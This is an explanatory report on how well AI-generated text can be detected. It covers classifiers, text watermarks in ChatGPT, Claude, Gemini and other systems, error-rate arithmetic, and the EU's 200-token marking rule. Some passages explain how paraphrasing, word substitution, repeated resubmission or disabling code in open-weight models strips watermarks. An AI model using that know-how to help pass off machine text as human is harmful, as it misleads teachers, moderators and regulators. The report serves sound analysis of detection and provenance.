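# How accurately AI-generated text can be identified across genres, lengths and levels of quality

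## What is being measured, and what genre, length and quality mean

Detecting AI-generated text means judging, from a piece of writing, whether a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) helped produce it. Teachers, publishers, social media companies and governments want to know a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether and how an AI model was involved. Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

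People often expect detection to work worst on mundane, short or low-quality writing. Testing this requires careful definitions, because "low-quality" covers several different properties and a useless detector can have high accuracy.

### Three ways of judging a text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a secret key leaves in a model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, and only a holder of the key can test for it, so the company behind the model decides who may check. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. OpenAI also gave researchers access first, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Watermarking depends on the developer's cooperation,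 and *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model to run on their own machine may be able to switch off its marking by deleting a few lines of code.

A classifier is software that judges from the wording alone, without a key. Its developers usually train it on large numbers of human and AI texts until it can separate the two. Readers also recognize some of the habits it can pick up. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly". Anyone can use a classifier on text from any model, and companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell access to theirs. Srinivasan thought such tools too inaccurate to rely on in early 2024. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that the best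 commercial ones have since become much better.

Human readers can judge a text without any tool, using everything on the page and what they know about the subject and the supposed author. Their skill varies. Jabarian and Imas, citing work by Jenna Russell and colleagues on people who often write with ChatGPT, accept that experts can spot AI prose but doubt that reading by hand could keep up with the volume. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) note in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that people became better judges when GLTR, an early software tool, showed them how predictable each word was.

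Watermarks and classifiers measure different things. If a person writes an essay in French and Claude translates it, the English version carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas are the person's. A classifier learns whatever rule its developers used to label their examples, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows how many rules are possible. One writer might ask an AI only to correct the grammar, another might take an outline from it and write every sentence, and a third might rebuild a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. Institutions could reasonably disagree about which of these count as AI-written, and the error rates depend on that choice. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero wrongly flagged very few of them,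 but the rate of wrong flags rose about tenfold when the study also counted the label "mixed" as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts.

### Predictable and open sentences

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Two hundred tokens come to about 150 English words. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then, in ordinary use, draws one at random according to those probabilities. Entropy measures how open that draw is:

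H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each candidate token, the sum runs over all candidates, and the result is in bits.

Anthropic's explanation of its watermark gives two examples. "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" has one right continuation, "Mathematica". If a model gives that word a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "grey", "overcast" or several other words, and if four of them have a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. These percentages are invented for illustration. Entropy adds up along a text, so 200 tokens as predictable as Newton's title hold about 16 bits, the same as eight tokens as open as the weather sentence. A watermark can use only the open choices, so a long predictable text may give it no more entropy to use than a very short open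 one.

Srinivasan ranks a children's story as easy to watermark, code or mathematics homework as harder, and a recitation of the Declaration of Independence as impossible, since there is only one correct way to recite it. OpenAI's figures for its own watermark show a similar pattern. Its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and in substantially fewer on mathematics (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

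Entropy describes the model's choice as it writes. Someone who has only the finished text can calculate perplexity, a related measure of how surprising the words are to some language model. Several early classifiers relied on perplexity because AI prose tended to be less surprising than human prose. But people also write predictably. Schnell notes that someone writing in a second language may keep to familiar words and constructions, and that technical fields encourage standard phrasing. In the extreme case, the wording contains no evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which almost any person or model will finish in the same way after the first few words.

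### What "low-quality" can mean

People who call a text mundane or poor may mean that its wording is predictable, that it is short, that it contains errors and slang, or that readers think little of it. A text can have any of these properties without the others. A recipe can be predictable but correct and useful. A rude social media post can be ten words long and contain a new insult. A thousand-word company newsletter can be free of errors but bore its readers, and a badly spelled letter can move them.

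Researchers can measure the first three with software. Pudasaini and colleagues describe each text by 38 linguistic features, whose separate dimensions include length, predictability and grammar. Merit is harder to measure because readers have to judge it, and formulas that seem to approximate it can be badly wrong. One common formula, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. In Jabarian and Imas's collection, the excerpts from old novels average a grade of almost 45 because some of them contain no full stops, so the formula treats each of those as one sentence.

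"Short" has no fixed meaning either. Jabarian and Imas group reviews averaging 80 to 133 words as short and test passages under 50 words separately, while OpenAI's 200-token passages are about 150 words long. There is a theoretical reason to expect length to matter for every method. Imagine that one knew exactly how probable each possible text was from a human source and from an AI source. If the two sources are equally common, Schnell shows, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is

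½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.8, the best possible detector still gets one text in ten wrong. A longer text contains everything in its own opening, so more text can never make the best detector worse. It need not make it much better, and the formula does not say which texts sit in the overlap. Schnell remarks that one might expect formulaic prose to sit there, but that only experiments can settle it.

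Genres usually differ in several of these properties at once. In Jabarian and Imas's collection, an Amazon review averages about 80 words, a news article 460 and a novel excerpt 967, so a detector that does worse on reviews than on novels may be reacting to length. Human and AI texts of equal length can also differ in reading level. The human Amazon reviews have an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 7.4, against 13.4 for the reviews that GPT-4.1 wrote to match them. A classifier could separate the two groups partly by formality, and might then have more trouble with an AI review requested in a casual style. Pudasaini and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own classifiers, which did well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on others.

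### Error rates and thresholds

Most detectors give a text a score and call the text AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector calls AI-generated, and the detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it catches. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot raise either.

A detector's score is not necessarily a probability. Schnell observes that "98% AI-generated" on a teacher's screen could be a rescaled model output, a percentile, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. Scales also differ greatly between detectors. In a table reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025), GLTR flags 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95, while another detector, Binoculars, flags none at either threshold. Comparing two detectors at "0.5" is therefore close to meaningless. Researchers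 usually choose each detector's threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate, then compare detection rates.

Some detectors can also abstain, meaning they give no verdict. Google's documentation for its SynthID text watermark describes two thresholds and three results: watermarked, not watermarked, and uncertain. Abstention protects human writers, but it makes detectors harder to compare. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai returned an error for some of the passages under 50 words, and they left it out of that part of the study. Scoring it only on the passages it could process would have meant comparing detectors on different sets of passages.

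Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given false positive rate. A detector that scores 90% of AI texts above every human text and the other 10% below every human text has an AUROC of 0.9, and it can catch 90% of AI texts with no false positives. A detector that scores 10% of human texts above every AI text and the other 90% below every AI text also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

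Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when most of the texts are AI-written or most are human-written. In Jabarian and Imas's study, RoBERTa, an older open-source classifier, missed fewer than 2% of AI texts at a threshold of 0.5 but flagged 95% of human texts. It would still be about 94% accurate on a collection in which 95% of the texts were AI-written. Where only 5% of texts are AI-written, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

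A detector's false positive rate depends on the kind of human writing it is tested on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to give a 1% rate on benchmark texts and measured higher rates on real web pages, although its way of counting overstates them somewhat. With watermarks, the rate also depends on the provider's key. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the average rate over all the keys a provider might have drawn from the rate for the one key it uses. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider using the tenth key wrongly flags one human text in ten. Some detectors avoid this problem by setting the threshold for their own key on a sample of human text, but their false positive rate then depends on the sample. In Dao and colleagues' tests of SynthID,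 every key missed the 1% target on Python code.

Even if a detector flags none of n human texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages in Jabarian and Imas's collection at a threshold of 0.5, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%.

Detection rates from two studies are comparable only if they use the same false positive rate and text length, and ideally similar human writing. Length alone can make a large difference. According to figures Rijo reports, doubling OpenAI's psychology passages from 200 to 400 tokens raised detection from about 80% to about 95%, with the false positive target still at 1%.

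### How often a flag is right

A teacher or moderator who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the text really is AI-generated. Neither error rate gives the answer, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of texts in that setting that really are AI-generated. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with images and video, gives the formula, and it applies equally to text:

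share of flags that are right = (b × D) / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

where b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate.

If 500 of 10,000 texts (5%) are AI-written and a detector catches 80% of them, it correctly flags 400. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human texts, so 400 of its 495 flags are right, or 81%. At a false positive rate of 5%, it flags 475 human texts, so only 400 of 875 flags are right, or 46%. Overall accuracy drops only from 98% to 94%.

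How often a detector's flags are right can depend as much on the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-written, as on the detector. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right, but if 1% are AI-written, only 16% of its flags are right.

The base rate is often unknown, and so is the detection rate on the texts a detector is actually used to judge. Researchers can measure false positives on real-world writing by running a detector on texts from before ChatGPT. The study of admissions essays did that, but could not count the AI essays its detectors missed, since nobody knew which applicants had used AI. It also found that false positive rates are higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. If errors were independent, a 1% false positive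 rate per essay would give an applicant with five essays a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive.

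## Text watermarks in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The designers of a watermark detector can calculate how unmarked text should score and set the threshold from that, so the detector, unlike a classifier, doesn't need to be trained on examples of AI prose. Google builds a watermark called SynthID-Text into Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. OpenAI introduced its own watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on October 5, 2026.

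These watermarks share a basic design. Before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to compute a number for every candidate for the next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same numbers. The software uses these numbers to influence the choice of token. To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the numbers and checks whether those for the tokens in the text are higher than expected by chance. The basic test requires neither the model nor the prompt.

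*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral in December 2026, compares text watermarking to a series of coin tosses that a computer generates from a secret seed. Each toss comes up heads half the time, so the series looks ordinary. Someone with the seed can generate the same series, and twelve tosses of a fair coin would match it only about once in 4,000 tries.

### Green lists and the z-score

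The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each token, the key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software raises the model's scores for all green tokens by a fixed amount, then the model draws a token as usual.

In the weather sentence, the four continuations were equally likely. If only "grey" is on the green list, adding 2 to the scores of green tokens multiplies the odds of "grey" by about 7.4, because the scores are logarithms. Its probability rises from 25% to 71%. Over a whole text, the model chooses more green tokens than a writer without the key would.

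The detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number on the green list and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in that count. A z of 2.33 or more occurs by chance in about 1% of unmarked texts, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate uses 2.33 as its threshold.

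If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25) and 40% of the tokens in a text are green, a 200-token text has 80 green tokens against an expected 50, and z is 30/6.12, or 4.9. Chance would produce a score that high roughly once in two million texts. A 25-token text with the same 40% has 10 green tokens against an expected 6.25, and z is only 1.7. The formula is also less accurate at this length, putting the chance of 10 or more green tokens at about 4% when the exact figure is 7%.

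Rearranging the formula gives the length at which a text with a certain share of green tokens reaches the threshold on average:

T = 2.33² × γ(1 − γ) / (share − γ)²

About half of the texts of that length still fall below the threshold, because the number of green tokens varies from text to text. Catching 95% of texts takes about three times as many tokens.

| Share of green tokens | Tokens to reach the threshold on average | Tokens to catch 95% of texts |
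|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45 | 146 |
| 35% | 102 | 322 |
| 30% | 407 | 1,243 |

The surplus over chance falls from 15 percentage points to 5 between the top row and the bottom one, and the required length grows ninefold. This is why watermarks are much harder to detect in predictable text.

Predictable text has only a small surplus of green words because the watermark seldom changes the model's choice. In Newton's title, for example, the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99%. If "Mathematica" is red and the 1% alternative is green, raising the green score by 2 lifts the alternative only to about 7%. The model still nearly always writes "Mathematica", which is on the green list a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) describes this problem in code, where most tokens are predictable and the z-score stays low. The watermark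 can also reduce quality, since raising the alternative from 1% to 7% makes the wrong title more likely.

Repetitive text causes a different kind of error because the formula treats every token as separate evidence, even though a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. A form that repeats the same 20 tokens ten times has 200 tokens but only about 20 independent ones. An unwatermarked block of 20 tokens has about a one-in-ten chance of containing 8 or more green ones. If it contains exactly 8, ten repetitions produce 80 green tokens out of 200 and a z of 4.9. Detectors can avoid most of these errors by counting each repeated sequence once. Repetition may partly explain why every SynthID key in Dao and colleagues' tests missed its false positive target on Python code.

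### Keeping the model's own probabilities

Newer schemes keep each token's probability the same on average over all possible keys, which avoids pushing the model towards unsuitable words. They use the key only as the source of randomness. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as varied as dice rolls, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can recognise the sequence. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

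Aaronson's method goes by the name Gumbel-max. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, explain it step by step. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1. If the model assigns the token a probability p, the software chooses the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

When two words are equally probable, the one with the higher R is chosen. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and their R values are 0.6 and 0.9, "grey" scores 0.36 and "overcast" scores 0.81. When one word is far more probable, it is chosen almost regardless of its R. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and an R of only 0.1, it still scores about 0.098, and the 1% alternative would need an R above 0.977 to score higher.

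The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in the text. In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high R, so each adds more on average, by at least 0.645 times the entropy of the choice in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

The watermark adds an average of about 1.08 points per token to the weather sentence and 0.05 to Newton's title. An unmarked 200-token text scores 200 on average and exceeds about 234 only 1% of the time. A watermarked text could gain those 34 extra points from 32 tokens as unpredictable as the weather sentence, even if the other 168 were completely predictable. A 200-token text as predictable as Newton's title would gain only about 10 points. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. If a user sets it to zero, the model always takes the most likely token, and the watermark can't influence the choice.

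Gumbel-max involves no randomness once the key is fixed, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. Sander and colleagues add that the model can get stuck in a loop, because when the same few tokens recur, the numbers generated from them recur too, and the model may choose the same next token each time. Companies want a chatbot to be able to give several answers to one question, so the systems now in use leave some randomness outside the key's control, which weakens the watermark.

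### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament among candidates. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates at random from its own probabilities, and the key assigns each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The full system uses many more candidates and many rounds, each with a new set of 0s and 1s. The detector averages the values of a text's tokens, and unmarked text averages about one half.

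In the weather sentence, the model draws two different words 75% of the time, and the key can then affect which one wins. The winner has a 1 in about 69% of cases. In Newton's sentence, the two draws differ about 2% of the time because both are nearly always "Mathematica", so the winner has a 1 in about 50.5% of cases. The model draws the words at random each time, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

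The evidence on how watermarks affect writing quality comes from the developers. Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's writing and reports that its own tests found no change in content, creativity or readability. In Google's trial, a watermarked model handled part of Gemini's traffic, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between it and the ordinary model. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side in a controlled study also saw no difference in quality.

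The limits Anthropic describes follow from the entropy of each word choice. A factual passage has fewer places where another word would be equally correct. Code often has to be exact, so it generally carries less of the mark than prose, although comments leave more freedom. After "2 + 2 =" there is normally one answer, so the watermark doesn't change it.

Proofreading leaves even less room for a watermark. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly every token in its output repeats what the person wrote, and only the corrections can carry a signal. If Claude changes 10 tokens in a 1,000-token essay, the expected z in the green-list scheme is only about 0.5, even if all ten are green. A detector may therefore classify a person's own draft as unmarked after Claude has lightly polished it.

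The watermark test also cannot measure how much of a text Claude wrote, and Anthropic states that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A text without Claude's watermark may still be AI-generated, because another company's model would use a different key and possibly a different method. According to Anthropic, some older Claude models may not mark their output reliably when a user changes sampling settings such as the temperature.

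### textGrain and its entropy budget

textGrain sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's freedom the key may use. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article for the newspaper China Science Daily, quotes an example from Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report. Suppose that the model has an equal chance of describing the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, both words keep their 50%. With any one key the choice is slightly biased, but it is still random.

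Entropy measures how much freedom the model has in choosing a word. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88, so a key that shifts the odds from even to 70/30 uses about 12% of the model's freedom at that point. The entropy budget, β, is the largest share that the key may use. With a budget of 0 there would be no watermark, and with a budget of 1 the key could determine the choice completely.

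The budget also affects how long a text must be for detection. If every choice in a text were like Li's example, the detector could count how often the text uses the word that the key favours, which would be 70% of the time on average in marked text and 50% in unmarked text. A marked text would reach the 1% threshold after about 34 tokens on average. If the key settled every choice, seven tokens would be enough, because an unmarked text would match all seven less than 1% of the time.

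Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out how the system handles a full vocabulary. The key sorts the tokens at random into a number of blocks, and each block's probability is the sum of its tokens' probabilities. The software then builds a table with a row for each block and m columns, and the key puts a random number in every cell. Next, the software distributes the probability over the cells so that as much as possible falls on high numbers. It has to respect three constraints:

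- each row must add up to the block's original probability;
- each column must add up to 1/m;
- D(π) ≤ β × H.

In the last line, H is the entropy of the model's choice, π is the distribution over the table, and D(π) measures how much the column reveals about the block. This is an optimal transport problem. textGrain draws on *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), in which Tsur, Long and colleagues looked for watermarks that would work better in predictable tasks such as coding.

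Finally, the system selects one column at random. The model draws a block according to the probabilities in that column, then draws a token from the block in proportion to the token's original probability. The detector looks up the cell for each token's block and column, converts its number to a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the same kind of logarithmic score as in Gumbel-max. Because the budget is a share of the entropy H, it shrinks as H does. At Newton's title, where H is 0.08 bits, a 12% budget allows the key to use only about 0.01 bits.

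OpenAI says the watermark caused no meaningful loss of performance in benchmark tests of its Astra model. Li told 樊 that the method should work in any language, but that developers cannot simply reuse OpenAI's English settings for Chinese. Chinese differs from English in vocabulary and statistics, so developers would have to recalibrate the budget. The published English results therefore do not show how well the system would work in other languages.

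### Length, subject and editing

OpenAI's own tests provide the most detailed public figures for a watermark in a major chatbot. Detection of psychology passages rose from 80% at 200 tokens to 95% at 400 tokens. If every passage carried an equally strong signal, detection should have reached about 98%. The lower figure suggests that signal strength varies between passages, and that some have little signal even at 400 tokens.

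Rijo points out that the text of OpenAI's announcement gives no percentages for mathematics, where detection was much lower. The announcement also says, without giving numbers, that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text.

Editing quickly reduces detection. In another test, 樊 reports that OpenAI's detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced 25%. The unedited rate is slightly below the 95% for psychology, so the two tests probably used different passages.

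A small edit weakens the watermark disproportionately because each token's number depends on the tokens before it. Replacing a word removes the evidence in that word and also scrambles the numbers of the next few. If each number depended on the two preceding tokens, for example, a token would keep its evidence only if it and those two were unchanged. If 10% of tokens were randomly replaced, about 73% (0.9³) would still count, and if 25% were replaced, about 42% (0.75³) would. With a detection rate of 92% before editing, signals weakened to those levels would be detected about 65% and 23% of the time, close to what OpenAI measured.

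Anthropic gives no detection rates for Claude's watermark. It says that light editing will probably not remove the mark completely, but that rewriting every word will. OpenAI's result shows that a partial remnant may be too weak to detect, since the detector usually misses a text with 42% of its watermark intact.

OpenAI restricts access to its text detector because it may miss watermarks or produce false positives. Li gives another reason in his interview with 樊. If anyone could use the detector without limit, people could change a text and resubmit it until the watermark disappeared. He expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged.

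### Predictable text and the cost of fixed columns

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee asked how weak a textGrain signal can become before no test can detect it. They modelled a text of n tokens in which a fraction of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing, so a larger p means heavier editing. They measured the uncertainty of each token choice as 1 minus the probability of the most likely token, and let it shrink as n^(−q), so that text becomes more predictable as q increases.

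They proved that a detector can in principle find textGrain when p + q < ½ and Gumbel-max when 2p + q < 1. If p is 0.25 and q is 0.3, textGrain is over its limit at 0.55, while Gumbel-max is under its limit at 0.8. If the text stays equally unpredictable as it gets longer (q = 0), both conditions reduce to p < ½, so the two schemes differ only in predictable text, with or without edits. For an unedited text to remain detectable, the uncertainty can shrink almost as fast as 1/n under Gumbel-max, but must shrink more slowly than 1/√n under textGrain. For 400 tokens, 1/n is 0.25% and 1/√n is 5%. These values indicate only scale, because the theorem describes what happens as texts become very long.

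The reason is the number of columns. With m columns, textGrain can make a token at most m times as likely as before, so eight columns can raise a 1% token to at most 8%. Under Gumbel-max, the key can make the same token certain. The token then has a number close to 1 and adds about 5 points to the detector's score. In highly predictable text, most of the evidence comes from these unlikely tokens. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that adding columns as texts get longer makes textGrain easier to detect if the entropy budget stays large enough. They also construct a simple scheme that uses the same amount of entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so an entropy budget does not by itself cause the problem.

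How much this matters in practice depends on the detector. OpenAI's report proposes simply adding up the scores, which is enough to reach textGrain's limit when the number of columns is fixed. With Gumbel-max, the same method also works only when p + q < ½. Gumbel-max is easier to detect in predictable text only with a test that gives proper weight to the rare high numbers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose such a test for textGrain. It uses the same token scores and does not require knowing the model's probabilities, the budget or the extent of the editing.

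### Detectors that give more weight to open choices

When a text is mostly predictable, the predictable tokens add random variation to the score and almost no signal. Meta's TextSeal reduces their influence. A small auxiliary model reads the text and estimates the entropy at each token, and the detector gives each token a weight between 0.1 and 1:

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)

Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies in the text. If they are 0 and 2 bits, a token as hard to predict as in the weather sentence gets a weight of 1, and one as predictable as in Newton's title gets about 0.14.

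Weighting tokens by entropy can greatly improve detection. A 200-token text watermarked by Gumbel-max with a single key might have 20 tokens as open as the weather sentence and 180 that are completely predictable. Without weights, the open tokens add about 22 points above chance, but the total varies randomly by about 14 points, so the text scores only 1.5 standard deviations above chance and the detector misses it. Weights of 1 for the open tokens and 0.1 for the predictable ones reduce the variation to under 5 points and raise the score to about 4.6 standard deviations above chance. This example assumes that the auxiliary model estimates the entropy correctly, which is harder without the original prompt. Weighting cannot help when a text has no open tokens.

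TextSeal also looks for short marked passages inside longer documents. In the green-list example, a 200-token passage had a z of 4.9. Inside a 2,000-token document that is otherwise human, the same 30 surplus green tokens give a z of only 1.5, because the human text adds variation. TextSeal's detector tests many stretches of the document separately. Sander and colleagues report that it still detects marked passages with confidence in documents ten times as long, where detectors that score the whole document fail. Testing many stretches creates more chances of a false positive, so such a detector needs a stricter threshold for each one.

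TextSeal switches at random between two keys so that the same prompt can produce different answers. The detector does not know which key produced which token, so it combines the scores from both. By the paper's formulas, using both keys equally doubles the text length needed for the same strength of evidence, while using the second key for one token in ten adds about 22%. Sander and colleagues still say that TextSeal's watermark is easier to detect than SynthID-Text's at every level of variety they tested, using 400-token answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. In their multilingual test, people made 6,000 comparisons in five languages and perceived no difference in quality. *TextSeal2* (2026) introduces a successor to the scheme.

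The Meta researchers also found that a model trained on TextSeal output picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. This can help a company detect when someone has trained a model on its model's output without permission. A watermark found in a text may therefore come from a model trained on the watermarked model's output.

Mistral's system combines a watermark, Keyrings, with a detector, TextOrca. Keyrings uses Gumbel-max with several sets of keys and secretly picks one set for each request, so that repeated prompts can get different answers. TextOrca weights tokens by their probability and calculates an upper limit on how often unmarked text would score as high. Mistral has proved the method's guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

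Mistral reports that TextOrca caught 91 to 95% of watermarked 256-token outputs from the model ML4 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 10 of every 10,000 human texts would be wrongly flagged, compared with 100 at OpenAI's 1%. The stricter rate raises the z threshold from 2.33 to 3.09, which by itself requires about 76% more text on average. In Mistral's comparison, its own watermark outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal-2 at a similar loss of variety. TextOrca also found more marked answers in TextSeal's output than Meta's detector did.

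OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each found their own system at least as good as the ones they compared it with. Their detection rates come from different models, lengths and error rates, so OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens and Mistral's 91 to 95% at 256 can't be used to rank the two systems. *EntroBench*, an academic benchmark by Qin, Tu and colleagues, is a useful check because it covers eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, after searching for good settings for each. The watermarks struggled to perform consistently across the three levels.

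## The European marking rule and its 200-token limit

OpenAI and Anthropic began to watermark text in the second half of 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act. The article requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a machine-readable form, so that the output can be detected as AI-generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission, the methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, with allowance for cost, the state of the art and the limitations of each type of content. This allowance gives regulators a reason to treat short texts differently, because they offer few word choices that can hold a mark.

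The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that come onto the market after that date. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, a later deadline that came from a recent package of amendments to the Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. According to draft guidelines summarised in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

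### The Code of Practice

The 200-token limit comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, not from the Act. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the Code on June 10, 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Australian Computer Society reported that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

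Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate for that purpose. A company that chooses another method has to justify it to national market surveillance authorities, which will assess each case individually. Few large providers therefore have a reason to depart from the Code's 200-token limit, although the Act doesn't contain it.

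The limit was a late addition. The first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December 2025, listed very short texts and software code as open questions. Marking very short texts would reduce their quality, according to the draft. The law firm Freshfields reports in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that signatories must now watermark "free-form text longer than 200 tokens" and may leave "very short text" unmarked.

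Free-form text is text outside a file, such as an answer copied from a chat window. It cannot carry metadata, the signed record of origin that a program can attach to an image or a document, so the Code accepts a single kind of mark for it. A short chatbot answer may have no mark. For images, audio, video and text inside files, signatories generally need at least two kinds, such as signed metadata and a watermark.

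The final Code also lets signatories choose whether to log what their models write, whereas the first draft required logging "where necessary". According to the law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Code treats logging as more suitable for text than for images or sound, but as insufficient on its own. A log can match a distinctive ten-word sentence, which is far too short for a watermark test.

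The Code also does not specify how well a watermark must work above the limit. According to PLMJ, signatories must show low error rates on varied samples, but regulators have not yet approved common benchmarks, so companies test their systems on material they choose themselves. In one such test, OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages, so it missed about one in five at the length where the duty to watermark begins, even on a favourable subject.

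### What 200 tokens leaves out

Two hundred tokens are about 150 words, so many everyday kinds of writing fall below the limit. The table converts some typical lengths at the same rate, three words to four tokens. The figures for reviews and news articles are averages from Jabarian and Imas's collection. The post is the longest that fits the 280-character limit Twitter, now X, adopted in 2017, at six characters per word including the space. The essay lengths are the minimum and maximum for the main essay in the Common Application, which many American universities use for admissions.

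| Text | Words | Tokens | Does the Code require a watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of 280 characters | 47 | 62 | No |
| Amazon review, average | 80 | 107 | No |
| Longest group of short reviews, average | 133 | 177 | No |
| Admissions essay, minimum | 250 | 333 | Yes |
| News article, average | 460 | 613 | Yes |
| Admissions essay, maximum | 650 | 867 | Yes |

A comment of a few sentences falls well below the limit. A two-line email is also exempt, but an email of three 60-word paragraphs is not. School essays are usually long enough for the duty to apply, so the limit affects teachers much less than it affects social media moderators or companies that publish customer reviews.

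Whether a provider has to watermark the same text can depend on how a user requests it. If a user asks for twenty 47-word posts in one answer, the model writes about 1,250 tokens and the provider has to watermark them. If the user's software requests the posts one at a time, each answer has about 62 tokens and the provider may leave them all unmarked, assuming the limit applies to each answer separately.

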